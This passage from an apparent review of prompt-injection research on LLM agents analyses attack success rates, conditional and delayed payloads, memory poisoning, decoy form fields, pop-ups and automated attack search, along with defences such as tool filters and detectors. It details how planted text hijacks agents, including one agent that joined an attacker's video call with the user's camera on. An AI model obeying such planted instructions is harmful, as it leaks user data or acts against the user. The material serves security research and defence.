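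Part of the trend therefore reflects competence, and a low attack success rate for a weak model is little evidence that it resists injections. But competence doesn't explain the whole trend, because Claude 3 Opus completed nearly as many tasks as GPT-4o and carried out the attacker's goal less than a quarter as often. The two models come from different companies and were trained differently, which may explain the gap.

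### Is it worth guessing the names?

A blind attacker may not know the user's name or the model's. In Debenedetti and colleagues' tests on GPT-4o, the payload succeeded 45.8% of the time with neither name, 47.7% with both names correct, and about 23% with one name wrong.

A guess pays off if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss. Let *g* be the gain in success rate when the names are right, *l* the loss when one is wrong, and *p* the probability that the guess is right. Using names beats the neutral wording when

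p × g > (1 − p) × l, which is the same as p > l / (g + l).

With AgentDojo's figures, *g* is 1.9 points and *l* is about 22.6, so including the names helps only if *p* exceeds 22.6 / 24.5, or about 92%. An attacker who guesses the names correctly 90% of the time would do slightly better to leave them out.

In the 2025 replication, *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, getting both names right added 4.1 percentage points to the neutral rate of 12.69%, and a wrong name subtracted 1.6. Using names therefore helps an attacker who guesses right more than about 28% of the time (1.6 / 5.7).

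These two results give opposite answers, and I don't think they deserve equal weight. 

The replication used only AgentDojo's banking tasks, pairing 16 user tasks with 4 attacker goals for 64 cases, so a drop of 1.6 points is about one case. In its comparison of defences, the same study reports 7.8% for undefended GPT-4o, which is lower than every figure in its test of names, so its results differ more between tables than between names.

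The goals differed too. All four asked the agent to email the user's personal data, and GPT-4o never complied when the payload asked for the password alone. The baseline had only about eight successes, so halving the rate would have removed about four. The researchers saw a loss of one, and chance could account for the difference.

AgentDojo's figures rest on ten times as many cases, but its 1.9-point gain is smaller than its margin of error of 3.9 points. An earlier version of the paper gave 53.1% for the payload with both names right, a gain of 7.3 points. With that gain, an attacker would break even by guessing right about 76% of the time. Only the loss from a wrong name is clearly larger than the noise. If that loss is real, an attacker needs to be right at least three times in four to benefit from using names.

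One possible reason for the loss is that AgentDojo's standing instructions give the user's name, Emma Johnson, so a message signed by someone else contradicts them. But the replication's standing instructions give the same name, so the contradiction can't explain why the loss was so small there.

The disagreement hardly matters to an attacker who posts on a public page, because the same text might reach thousands of users and no single name would be right for more than a few of them. An attacker who emails a known person has the user's name and only has to guess the model. In the earlier version of the AgentDojo paper, the attack succeeded 49.8% of the time with the right user name and no model name, so this attacker has little reason to guess the model.

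### What simple defences did

Debenedetti and colleagues also tested several simple defences on GPT-4o. One repeats the user's request after every tool call. Another runs a small classifier over each tool result and stops the agent if it detects a prompt injection. A third, the tool filter, has the model choose the tools it needs for the user's task before it reads any outside data, and removes the rest. The 2025 replication tried the same defences on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks and on a larger set of 48.

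| Defence | AgentDojo, all environments | Replication, 16 banking tasks | Replication, 48 banking tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | 7.8% | 11.4% |
| Repeating the request | 27.8% | 0% | 7.3% |
| Injection detector | about 8% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Tool filter | 7.5% | 3.1% | 1.0% |

Repeating the user's request also raised the share of AgentDojo user tasks that GPT-4o completed when not under attack, from 69% to 86%. The researchers suppose that the repetition puts more emphasis on the original instructions. It left more than half of the attacks working, perhaps because the "Important message" payload doesn't contradict the user's request and only tells the model to do something else first. Debenedetti and colleagues expect that an attacker who knew about this defence could get round it by also telling the model to ignore future instructions.

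In the replication, repeating the request stopped every attack on the 16 banking tasks, but it also cut the share of those tasks that the agent completed when there was no attack from 87.5% to 25%. On the 48 tasks, it interfered far less with the agent's work but stopped far fewer attacks. A defence's results can evidently depend heavily on the choice of tasks.

The detector raised so many false alarms that GPT-4o completed only 21% of user tasks under attack, compared with 50% when it had no defence.

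The tool filter works because most of AgentDojo's users only want the agent to read something, while most attackers want it to send or change something. If the user asks for a summary of their emails, the agent can drop the tool for sending emails, and then even a persuasive payload can't make it send one.

The filter can't remove a tool that the user's task needs, though. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the agent must keep the payment tool, and an attacker who has planted text in the file needs no other tool to have money sent elsewhere. In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools for the user's task are likewise enough for the attack. If the payload worked as often in these cases as it did overall, about 8% of all attacks would get through even a perfect filter. The measured rate was 7.5%, so the filter seems to have stopped nearly everything it could.

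It also fails when the agent can't plan its tools in advance because the result of one call determines the next. It can fail, too, when a user gives the agent several tasks in one conversation, since a payload could ask the agent to wait for a task that comes with the right tools. Some attackers don't need an extra tool call. For example, a hotel that plants text in its own listing to get itself recommended only has to influence the agent's answer.

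### The January 2025 hijacking tests

The AgentDojo paper describes a framework meant to be extended with new attacks, and warns against judging a defence by the default attacks alone. In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), showed why. It tested Anthropic's October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was among the models that best resisted AgentDojo's attacks.

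CAISI staff and testers from the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks specifically for this model, according to CAISI's *Technical Blog*. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the Workspace tasks and measured them on held-out Workspace tasks. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%.

The new attacks also worked in the Slack, Travel and Banking environments, though they weren't written for them. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed information about the environment they are attacking. This is good evidence that an attacker doesn't need to know the task or the tools. It doesn't show that an attacker can succeed without knowing the model, because the testers had chosen their target and could revise each attack after seeing how the model responded.

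CAISI also added goals that AgentDojo lacked, including one in which the agent downloads and runs a program from an untrusted address. It then tried each attack 25 times on five goals of varying seriousness. The average success rate rose from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25.

The success rate rose only to 80% over 25 attempts, which means that some attacks failed nearly every time and others eventually worked. If every attempt had had the same independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost always have succeeded. Repeating an attack needs no feedback, so a blind attacker can do it when an agent reads the attacker's text repeatedly.

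An average success rate over goals can also hide how often the dangerous ones succeed. The agent often ran the malicious program. Goals that involved stealing a lot of data succeeded less often, but they would do much more harm than a stray email.

AgentDojo's original results and CAISI's figures all come from models released in 2024 or earlier. Rashidi tried the authority and urgency wording on Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out a year after the Sonnet that CAISI tested. The wording failed in all 100 runs, partly because the agent often answered without calling the tool that held the payload. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes CAISI's later work with Gray Swan, the UK institute and several AI companies on data from a much larger public contest.

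## 2024 to 2025: instructions that apply only if a condition holds

The "Important message" payload gives the same instruction to every agent that reads it. An attacker can also make an instruction apply only to some agents, or only at a certain moment, by adding a condition such as "if the user is a manager", "if a search tool is available" or "when the user says thanks". The attacker doesn't need to know whether the condition holds, because the model can check it against its context, which usually contains its tool descriptions and the conversation so far, and often the user's name.

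A condition can keep a payload inactive for most readers, so fewer people notice it. Several conditions in one text can give different readers different instructions. Benchmarks have mostly ignored both uses. *The Devil is in the Context* compares nine benchmarks and finds that they consist mainly of unconditional attacks, apart from a few built to study conditions.

### Whether the reader is an AI

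Both people and agents read public web pages, and an opening that addresses only AI systems shows people that they can skip what follows. Every model meets this condition, so it can't be used to target particular agents. It is not known whether the opening also makes a model more likely to obey.

In *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026) give the example of a payload that acts only if the application is a coding assistant. An attacker could use this condition to avoid asking a calendar assistant to edit source code, a request that would fail and might alert the user. The researchers didn't test the condition, and they left conditions on identity, type of work and date for later study.

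### Who the user is

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Word and Teams, has access to the user's name, job title and manager when it answers. The security researcher Johann Rehberger used this in a test he described in March 2024 in *Who Am I?*, a post on his blog, Embrace The Red. He sent the same email to himself and two other people. Most of it was a biography of Albert Einstein, but it also contained a separate instruction for each recipient by name. The three then joined a video call and asked Copilot to analyse the email.

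The same text produced a different response for each of the three recipients, as intended. Copilot greeted Rehberger under the name "Copirate" and didn't summarise anything. It told the second recipient that the message was not for them and denied access. It gave the third a summary of the biography that replaced the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology with the University of Washington.

Rehberger knew the product, what user information it gave the model, and all three names. A stranger posting on a public page would not know the names, but Rehberger also proposes conditions that don't require any: one response if the user wants a summary, another if they want a translation, and a third if they have a manager's job title. The test shows that Copilot could match instructions to readers, but not how reliably, because Rehberger reports only one demonstration per recipient.

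Microsoft replied that the issue did not require immediate servicing. Rehberger hadn't expected much more, since nobody had a reliable fix for prompt injection. He thought the main mitigation was the notice under Copilot's answers that AI-generated content may be incorrect. Few users would take that notice to mean that someone else might be controlling the answer.

A condition on the user's identity mainly helps the attacker choose a victim. Later in 2024, Rehberger disclosed a data theft attack on Copilot in Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot*, which lists such a condition as optional. The rest of the attack works without it.

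### Which tools or data are available

At the DEF CON security conference in August 2024, Michael Bargury presented several attacks on Copilot. In one demonstration, Copilot leaked data after the user asked for a summary. Willison's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* quotes the hidden text of an email from that demonstration. The text apologises for a mistake in the earlier instructions, withdraws the request for a summary, and then gives an instruction that applies only if the model has a search tool.

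Telling a model to search only if it has a search tool adds less than it seems to. A model without the tool couldn't search anyway, and a model that has it has already read the tool's description. The condition might still keep a model without the tool from telling the user that it couldn't carry out a strange request. It also lets the attacker list different actions for different tools in one text.

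An instruction can instead depend on which data the user asks about. In one published attack that *The Devil is in the Context* classifies, text planted in a spreadsheet cell took effect when the user asked a command-line assistant about a particular customer. The assistant collected information from other customers' rows and printed it as a control sequence, which the macOS Terminal turned into a network request to the attacker. The model didn't need to call a tool to send the data, because Terminal sent it when displaying the answer.

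### Waiting for the user's next message

A condition can also refer to a future event. In November 2023, while testing Google's chatbot Bard, now called Gemini, Rehberger found that Google had restricted what Bard could do after reading untrusted content. Planted instructions could make it look up flights, hotels or videos, but not use the Workspace extension, which reads the user's documents and email. The restriction lasted only for that turn, meaning one user message and the assistant's response to it.

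Rehberger wrote an email telling Gemini that if the user submitted a new request, it should find a document about cats in the user's Drive and print it. As Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini* describes, the user asked Gemini about the email and then asked something else, and Gemini fetched the document. Almost anyone who continues the conversation meets this condition, but it delays the action to a turn in which the restriction no longer applied.

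Google confirmed that it was tracking the issue. According to Techzine, the company limited Gemini's ability to display links that could leak data, but took no further steps against delayed instructions themselves.

Rehberger returned to the method in February 2025, in Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*. By then Gemini could save facts about a user for future conversations, but it generally would not do so while processing untrusted content. Rehberger knew about the memory tool and this restriction, but an attacker who gives someone a document doesn't know what they will say after reading its summary. Rehberger's payload therefore steered the conversation towards a predictable reply.

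The document was again about Einstein. Its planted text told Gemini to end the summary with an instruction to save certain "memories" if the user typed "yes", "sure" or "no", and with an offer to tell the user more about Einstein. Most people would answer that offer with one of those words. In the demonstration the user said yes, and Gemini saved that the user was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

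By then the instruction was in Gemini's own summary as well as in the document. According to Rehberger, Gemini took the user's "yes" as a direct request to use the memory tool. *The Devil is in the Context* also describes a similar attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot summarised a document and asked whether the information was helpful, and either answer made it store a malicious instruction.

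Google rated the Gemini problem as low in both likelihood and impact. It told Ars Technica, as quoted by Fudzilla, that the attacker would have to trick someone into summarising a malicious document, and that this was "not a scalable, specific vector of abuse". Gemini notifies users when it saves a memory, so they can delete a false one. Rehberger replied that the harm to an individual could still be significant, and recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before saving a memory.

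### Calendar invitations that opened windows

Six months later, Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used delayed instructions to act outside the chat. The attacker needs the victim's email address and sends a calendar invitation with the payload in its title. The invitation appears in the victim's calendar unless they have restricted who can add events. The payload does nothing until the victim asks Gemini about upcoming meetings.

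The delay was necessary because of how Google had built the assistant. A central model, the orchestrator, passes work to specialised agents for the calendar, email, home devices and so on. Only the orchestrator can start another agent, and each agent's context is private. The calendar agent therefore couldn't switch on a boiler, but it returned the event titles to the orchestrator, including the one that contained the planted instruction. In the home-appliance attacks, the instruction was for Gemini to wait until the user typed "thank you", "thanks", "sure" or "great". When the user thanked Gemini for reading out the events, the orchestrator started the home agent, which opened the windows or turned on the boiler or the lights.

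Other invitations made Gemini start a Zoom call that streamed video of the user, or open a web page that revealed the user's approximate location. One made Gemini delete a calendar event when the user said any English word of more than two letters. Another attack used two invitations. The first had an instruction to put the names of the day's events into a web address whenever the user asked about the calendar, and the second had an instruction to open that address when the user said thanks.

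Nassi and colleagues attacked only their own accounts. They did not know how the user would word a request, but they knew that the accounts had internet-connected windows and a boiler, and several payloads included the assistant's internal commands. A real attacker would have had to guess which devices the victim owned, though lights are a fairly safe guess. The paper lists 14 scenarios and supports them with videos, but gives no success rates. It relies on Rehberger's earlier demonstration for false memories, and it describes a self-spreading worm only as something an attacker could build from the email theft.

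The researchers reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025, and Google asked for 90 days to respond. It then required user confirmation for more sensitive actions, tightened its handling of suspicious links, and deployed classifiers to filter out malicious instructions. Google said in a statement that these protections reached all users before the paper came out. It also called the attack novel, although Rehberger had reported delayed instructions to the company in November 2023.

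Google responded much more strongly than it had to the memory attack, which it had called unscalable because each victim had to summarise a malicious document. Nassi and colleagues point out that their attacker reaches another victim just by sending another invitation, and that people ask about their meetings every day.

### Why waiting gets past defences

Gemini's first restriction covered only one turn, but the planted text stayed in the conversation. The tool filter that Debenedetti and colleagues tested on AgentDojo has a similar gap, which they foresaw. An agent can read a payload during one task and follow it during a later task that needs the tool the attack requires.

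A delayed payload also gets past tests that look for an immediate effect, such as the known-answer detection that Liu and colleagues tried. MELON, a newer defence, runs the agent a second time with the user's task hidden and compares its behaviour in the two runs. A conditional payload does nothing in such tests unless they happen to meet its condition.

An experiment in *The Devil is in the Context* is consistent with this argument. The researchers rewrote 40 AgentDojo cases that had never succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, making them conditional, close to the topic of the user's task, and aimed at changing the content of an action instead of adding a new one. The rewritten attacks succeeded in 7 of 40 cases (17.5%) with no defence and 8 of 40 (20%) with MELON, a difference of only one case. Because all three properties changed together, the experiment doesn't show how much the condition contributed.

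Training can leave the same gap. Meta-SecAlign-70B is a version of Llama-3.3-70B that its developers trained to treat instructions in outside data as content. Szczepaniak and colleagues found that the model never obeyed a planted order in the turn when it read the order, but it carried out 11.8% of conditional orders, always in the later turn when the user supplied the trigger. They think this is because the order is by then part of the conversation's history, which the training didn't cover.

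### Conditional and plain orders compared

Szczepaniak and colleagues also ran the most direct test of whether a condition helps an injection succeed. They wrote 896 pairs of payloads for AgentDojo's four environments. The payloads in each pair had the same malicious goal and sat in the same document, but one gave the order outright, while the other, which they call an "explosive prompt", told the agent to act when the user said or asked for something particular.

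Each run had two turns. In the first, the agent did a harmless task that made it read the payload. In the second, the user sent a message containing the trigger, which was the same for both versions. An attack counted as successful if the agent called the tool for the malicious goal in either turn.

| Model | Plain order | Conditional order | Conditional order obeyed before the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
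| Grok-4.20 (without reasoning) | 0.0% | 34.2% | 0.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1% | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0% | 19.4% | 2.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4% | 18.6% | 10.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 13.1% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| Average | 2.4% | 16.5% | 1.9% |

The conditional version worked better on every model. The second turn alone doesn't explain the difference, because the plain order had the same second turn and no model obeyed it there. Szczepaniak and colleagues suggest that models have learned to refuse commands to act immediately, while a conditional order looks like an addition to what the user wants.

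With Grok-4.20, payloads triggered by a closing remark such as "thanks" or "bye" succeeded 59.6% of the time, against 19.3% for those triggered by the user asking for some action. This may be partly because a user who says thanks has left the model with no other task. Closing remarks also suit a blind attacker, since people thank assistants after all kinds of tasks.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The plain order was a bare command, and a polite message in the user's name, like the one that did so well on AgentDojo, would have been a stronger comparison. In a separate test by the same researchers on an undefended Llama-3.3-70B, the plain order succeeded 18.7% of the time and the conditional one 27.3%, a much smaller gap than on Llama-3.1-70B.

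They also tested both versions on eight coding agents and Google Assistant in August 2026, with 30 attacks of each version per product. The conditional instructions succeeded 43–83% of the time and the plain ones at most 3%. Most of the coding agents were running small or fast models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so these rates may not apply to the strongest models.

### What a condition costs the attacker

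A conditional instruction has to describe the trigger as well as the action, so it is longer and has a recognisable grammatical form. In tests by Szczepaniak and colleagues, the published classifier PIGuard flagged 47% of conditional payloads and only 24% of plain ones before any extra training, although they present conditional payloads as able to evade existing detectors. After they trained it on examples of both, it flagged about 94% of each. The retrained classifier also cut the success rate of conditional attacks on an agent by about three quarters, but the researchers didn't test it against attackers who reword the condition to avoid detection.

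People may also notice the text. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini's memory, the condition appeared in the summary on the user's screen, and the attack depended on the user overlooking it. An attacker can hide text in an email or a document, but has less control over what the assistant repeats.

The model also has to judge the condition correctly. Llama-3.1-8B carried out 10.3% of the conditional orders before the trigger had appeared, and Llama-3.3-70B carried out 12.0% (last column of the table). Acting early defeats the purpose of the condition, which is to wait until the user isn't paying attention. The other models in the table rarely acted early, but most of them ignored most of the orders even after the trigger.

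Finally, the trigger has to occur while the payload is still in the context. The earlier formula for a blind attacker's chances therefore needs another factor:

P(hijack) = P(reads the payload) × P(condition comes true in time) × P(has the tool at that point) × P(carries out the goal, given all this)

The experiment set the second factor to 1 by always supplying the trigger. Its averages imply that the conditional version does better if at least 15% of users type the trigger (2.4 / 16.5), assuming that no conditional order works without its trigger. Enough users might well type "thanks". A condition that names one person, posted where anyone might read it, would not be met often enough, and makes sense only if the attacker wants to target that person. Waiting can also raise the third factor, as it did when Gemini's Workspace extension became available in the second turn.

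Szczepaniak and colleagues tested only two-turn conversations and leave open whether a payload would survive a longer session, in which the application may shorten or summarise the history. An instruction that exists only in one chat is lost when the user starts another.

Long-term memory removes that limit. *Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) describes an attack in which an agent reads a planted email and silently saves the instruction to its memory. When the user mentions money, health, legal matters, taxes or identity in a later, unrelated session, the instruction makes the agent send the user's personal information to the attacker. The instruction remains active in every session until someone removes it. With some kinds of memory, users cannot inspect what the agent has stored, so they would not get the kind of warning that Gemini's users did.

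## 2024 to 2026: text and page elements planted for web agents

The agents in AgentDojo read emails and web pages through tools that return text. A web agent instead clicks links and fills in forms in a browser, and a computer-use agent operates a whole desktop. In an *environmental injection*, an attacker plants text or interface elements in the pages or screens an agent works on, such as a comment under a post, a fake button or an extra form field.

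### Three views of a page

The agent's software can pass a page to the model as HTML, an accessibility tree or a screenshot. HTML is the page's source code, which includes labels, comments and elements that the browser doesn't display. The accessibility tree is a shorter outline that browsers prepare for screen readers, listing the page's buttons, links, fields and text by name. A screenshot shows the page as a person sees it. Many agents combine a screenshot with one of the text forms, and some add a numbered tag to every clickable item so the model can choose a number instead of working out where to click.

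An agent may receive a page as HTML, a screenshot or an accessibility tree, and each form lets different planted content through. Transparent text stays in the HTML but doesn't appear in a screenshot. Words drawn inside an image appear in a screenshot, but an agent that reads only the page's code can miss them, as Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Web*. An image's alternative text, written for people who can't see the image, reaches the accessibility tree but not the screenshot. A comment in ordinary visible text reaches the model in all three forms, which suits an attacker who doesn't know what kind of agent will visit.

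An attacker who can't see the user's request can also guess its general purpose from the page and write the injection to fit. Someone who sends an agent to a checkout page is probably buying something, and someone who sends one to a software project's list of issues probably wants to read or answer them.

### Invisible fields in a form

In *EIA*, Liao, Mo and colleagues (2024) describe the Environmental Injection Attack, which aims to steal personal data that a user has given an agent, such as an email address or card details. They assume that the attacker can change the website's code, because a malicious developer works on it or an honest one has used a contaminated code library. The attacker knows neither the user's task nor what the agent has done so far. But the agent will enter a recipient's name in the recipient field whatever the user is buying, so the attacker can plant a decoy version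 of that field.

The researchers built two kinds of decoy. Form injection added a new form with a message that this was the right place to enter information such as the recipient's name. The message went either in the form's text or in a label meant for screen readers. Mirror injection copied the real field, including its style and naming, and put the message in the copy's label. The decoys were transparent. Once the agent had typed into one, a script sent off the data and removed the decoy so the agent could carry on with the real field.

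Liao and colleagues attacked SeeAct, a web agent that uses both screenshots and HTML. They tested it offline on saved pages, using 177 steps that involve personal data. The steps came from Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on real websites. Each test began at one of these steps, with the earlier actions already in the agent's history. They placed the decoys at eight positions relative to the real field. The table gives the average success rate over all positions, with the rate at the best position in brackets.

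| Model | Correct steps, no attack | Form, message in text | Form, message in label | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 78% | 45% (67%) | 44% (58%) | 38% (70%) |
| Llava-1.6-Qwen-72B | 55% | 35% (49%) | 22% (41%) | 18% (43%) |
| Llava-1.6-Mistral-7B | 10% | 11% (16%) | 6% (8%) | 5% (9%) |

Position mattered most for the mirror decoy. With GPT-4V, it succeeded 70% of the time when placed directly above the real field, 25% directly below it and 4% at the bottom of the page. The researchers think this is partly because the agent comes to the upper copy first. At its best position, the decoy worked almost as often as the agent performed steps correctly without an attack.

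Liao and colleagues also tried to make the agent type in the user's whole request, which might include travel dates and a destination as well as an email address. This never worked with a transparent decoy, because SeeAct first decides what to do from the screenshot alone and only then uses the HTML to find the right element. The decoy didn't show in the screenshot, so the agent still planned to type a name, and the attack could only change where the name went. When the researchers made the decoy faintly visible, GPT-4V typed the full request in up to 16% of steps, while the other two models never did.

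The attack was hard to detect. VirusTotal, a service that scans for malicious code, flagged none of the altered pages. The agent usually continued its task correctly after leaking the data, so the user would have had little reason to suspect anything. Three warnings in the system prompt made almost no difference. A person looking closely might notice the blank space that a hidden field takes up, but an attacker could remove the space by adjusting each page by hand.

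Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) object in *WASP* that attacks like this one assume too powerful an attacker, because someone who controls the form fields on a shop's checkout page can collect visitors' card numbers without hijacking any agent. Liao and colleagues answer that ordinary attacks on websites can't obtain the user's full request, because the user never types it into the page. This is a fair answer, but only for the goal that succeeded at most 16% of the time. The 70% figure mainly shows that the agent couldn't tell a decoy from the real field.

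### Pop-ups

An attacker can put a pop-up on a screen without controlling the whole site, for instance by buying an advertising slot or emailing a clickable image. In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) tested whether agents would click on pop-ups that an experienced person would ignore. They used 50 easy desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark and 72 easy web tasks from VisualWebArena, and added a pop-up to the agent's view at every step where there was room.

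Each pop-up had a heading to attract attention, an instruction to click, a banner such as "OK" and, for agents that also read text, an alternative description. In the default test, the attacker knew the user's request and the pop-up's position, so the heading summarised the request and the instruction gave the pop-up's exact coordinates or tag number. Five models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, clicked on the pop-up in 86% of the steps where it appeared.

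The researchers then tried two headings that an attacker could write without seeing the request. One was a generic fake virus warning. For the other, GPT-4o guessed the request from what was on the screen.

| Heading | Desktop, screenshots only (GPT-4 Turbo) | Desktop, tagged screenshots and text (GPT-4 Turbo) | Web, tagged screenshots and text (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of the actual request | 93.3% | 91.8% | 62.1% |
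| Fake virus warning | 90.0% | 58.3% | 1.1% |
| Guess at the request | 53.9% | 34.4% | 8.0% |

The virus warning worked almost as well as the real request on the agent that saw only screenshots, which tended to deal with the "virus" before starting the user's task. The warning was much less effective on agents that also received it as text. Zhang, Yu and Yang suggest that safety training, which is mostly text-based, protected those agents.

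Guessing the user's request worked much less well than knowing it. On the desktop, the guess did worse than the virus warning, probably because the same screen can precede many different tasks and a wrong guess gives the agent no reason to click. The guess came from a single prompt, though, and an attacker who put more work into it might do better.

The tests of the other elements kept the summary of the real request in the heading:

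- **Instruction.** When the pop-up just told the agent to "click here", the success rate of the screenshot-only agent fell from 93.3% to 11.3%. The agents with tags lost much less, because they could read the pop-up's number off the screen.
- **Banner.** Replacing "OK" with "ADVERTISEMENT" left the rate above 55% in every setting.
- **Alternative text.** Leaving it empty lowered the rate from 91.8% to 68.1% on the desktop and from 62.1% to 42.9% on the web.
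- **Size and wording.** Halving the pop-up's size hardly mattered, but agents clicked on a blank pop-up less than 4% of the time, so most of the effect came from the words.

Zhang, Yu and Yang conclude that the attacker needs the user's request but can mostly do without other information, such as the pop-up's position. Their results contradict this for the agent that saw only screenshots. No test combined an unknown request with an unknown position, so the success rate in that case is unknown and probably lower than the table suggests.

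These rates are per step, and a task has many steps. Where agents clicked on less than a fifth of the pop-ups, the share of tasks with at least one click was usually several times higher. A system prompt that told the agent to ignore pop-ups had almost no effect. Also telling it to ignore on-screen instructions to click lowered the attack's success rate by about a quarter on average.

### WASP: starting an attack and finishing it

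Evtimov and colleagues built a benchmark whose attackers have only the powers of an ordinary user. It uses working copies of GitLab, where programmers share code, and of a Reddit-like forum. The attacker can open an issue, write a post or leave a comment, but can't change the page's layout or create pop-ups.

The user asks for something simple, such as adding a thumbs-up to an issue. The attacker has 21 goals, including deleting the user's project, adding an outsider as its owner and changing the email address on the user's account. Each goal is tested with two user tasks and two kinds of payload, making 84 cases.

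In the main tests, the attacker knows the user's task and writes in the payload that the agent must first visit a certain page and do something there to complete that task. The "Important message" in AgentDojo likewise presents the attacker's goal as a first step rather than a replacement for the user's task.

Evtimov and colleagues measured success in two ways. GPT-4o read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the payload had diverted the agent from the user's task. A program checked whether the agent had achieved the attacker's goal on the site.

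| Agent | Diverted | Attacker's goal achieved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 32.1% | 1.2% |
| GPT-4o, accessibility tree and tagged screenshot | 42.9% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, screenshots | 53.6% | 3.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, screenshots | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| o1, accessibility tree as tool results | 85.7% | 16.7% |

The figures for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, come from the more vulnerable of two setups. OpenAI had trained o1 to give tool results the lowest authority, and o1 saw the page only through tool results, yet it was the most easily diverted model.

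The researchers also tested a generic version of the payload, which referred only to "your task", on two agents whose system prompts warned them about injections. It diverted GPT-4o about two thirds less often than the payload tailored to the task (7.1%, down from 22.6%) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a third less often (32.1%, down from 50.0%). The effect on completed attacks is harder to judge because there were so few. GPT-4o completed one of 84 with each version, while Claude completed three with the tailored payload and none with the generic one.

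### Why so few attacks were completed

Part of the gap comes from how the two measures are defined. An agent counts as diverted as soon as it starts to act on the payload, but completing the attacker's goal usually takes several steps, and the agent can make a mistake or return to the user's task at any of them.

Evtimov and colleagues labelled GPT-4o's actions by hand for one user task and all 21 attacker goals. In nearly half the cases, its first action after reading the payload served the attacker. It sometimes returned to the user's request later, but it often clicked on irrelevant things while still reasoning about how to achieve the attacker's goal. They call this "security through incompetence".

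The agents' results without any attack support this explanation. They completed 2% to 21% of a standard set of tasks on the same kinds of sites. The most capable agent, o1, also completed about a fifth of the attacks that diverted it, compared with about a tenth for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Attacks also failed because some agents see only the current page, its address and the user's request at each step, so they lose the attacker's instruction when they leave the page that contained it. For these agents, the researchers put the instruction into the address of a link, where it stayed visible after the agent followed the link. With GPT-4o, this raised the rate of diversions from 23.8% to 61.9% and of completed attacks from 0% to 7.1%.

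The link worked differently on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which saw only screenshots. It diverted the agent far more often than plain text did (85.7% against 31.0%) but led to slightly fewer completed attacks (4.8% against 7.1%). The researchers think this is because a browser window may not show all of a long address, so the agent followed the link without seeing what to do next. An attacker who doesn't know how the agent views pages can't tell whether to use a link or plain text.

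As with AgentDojo, these results suggest that better agents will be in more danger unless developers also train them to resist injections.

### Payloads fitted to the task

Shapira and colleagues report much higher success rates with what they call task-aligned injections, which present the attacker's instruction as help with the user's task. For example, an attacker might disguise a comment as a system note, then use it to claim that the page is out of date and link to a newer version, or to recommend another site for a more complete analysis. The researchers avoided override commands because the agent might recognise them.

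The researchers built a site about European cities, posted such comments on it as text or images, and asked four agents (OpenAI's Operator, Browser Use, Do Browser and OpenOperator) to summarise or analyse the page. The paper describes nine kinds of harm, such as stealing passwords, reading local files, posting in the user's name and trapping the agent in an endless loop, and reports success rates of 80–100%. In one demonstration, Do Browser joined the attacker's video call with the user's camera and microphone on, reasoning that this would improve its summary.

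The attacker in this study can't see the agent's prompts or reasoning and can only post content on the page. But the researchers also acted as the user, so they knew the user would ask for a summary or something similar. A note offering a more complete analysis fits almost any such request, so these payloads are neither fully generic nor fully tailored to the task. They work best when the user gives an open-ended request and leaves the agent to plan the steps. Operator, for instance, rarely posted a comment without asking the user first unless the user had told it to handle the task "end-to-end".

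*MUZZLE* (Syros, Rose and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole search for attacks. The system runs the agent on the user's task and records everything the agent exchanges with its language model. Other models use this record to pick out parts of the page that the agent reads and an ordinary user could edit, such as an issue comment. The system puts a placeholder there and runs the task again to see where the text ends up in the model's input. It then tries payloads in that part of the page. If the agent ignores a payload, the system rewords it, and if the text never reaches the model, the system chooses another part of the page.

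The system also gives the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary task, records the steps that achieve it, and uses them to write the payload. The payload can then include instructions for reaching the goal, which probably helps with the problem that stopped most attacks in WASP.

The system found 44 attacks that achieved their goals, across four web applications, several models and two agent programs, and a person checked each one. Syros and colleagues ran the search five times for each of 11 combinations of site and goal, with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The agent adopted the attacker's goal in 43 of the 55 runs and achieved it in 18. Each run could include many attempts, so these are not success rates for a single payload.

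Other attacks failed because GPT-4o often stopped when an instruction contained words such as "delete" or "drop", which looks like the result of safety training. It also never managed to set up a webhook that would have sent the project's activity to the attacker, apparently because the form was too long. Three of the attacks crossed from one application to another. In one, a listing on a marketplace site led the agent to delete a table in a separate database.

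The attackers in these studies knew very different amounts:

| Study | What the attacker controls | What the attacker knows or observes |
|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | The site's code | What each field is for, but not the user's task or earlier actions |
| Zhang, Yu and Yang | A pop-up | Everything in the default test; other tests withhold the request or the position |
| Evtimov and colleagues | A post, issue or comment | The user's task in the main tests, only the site in the generic ones |
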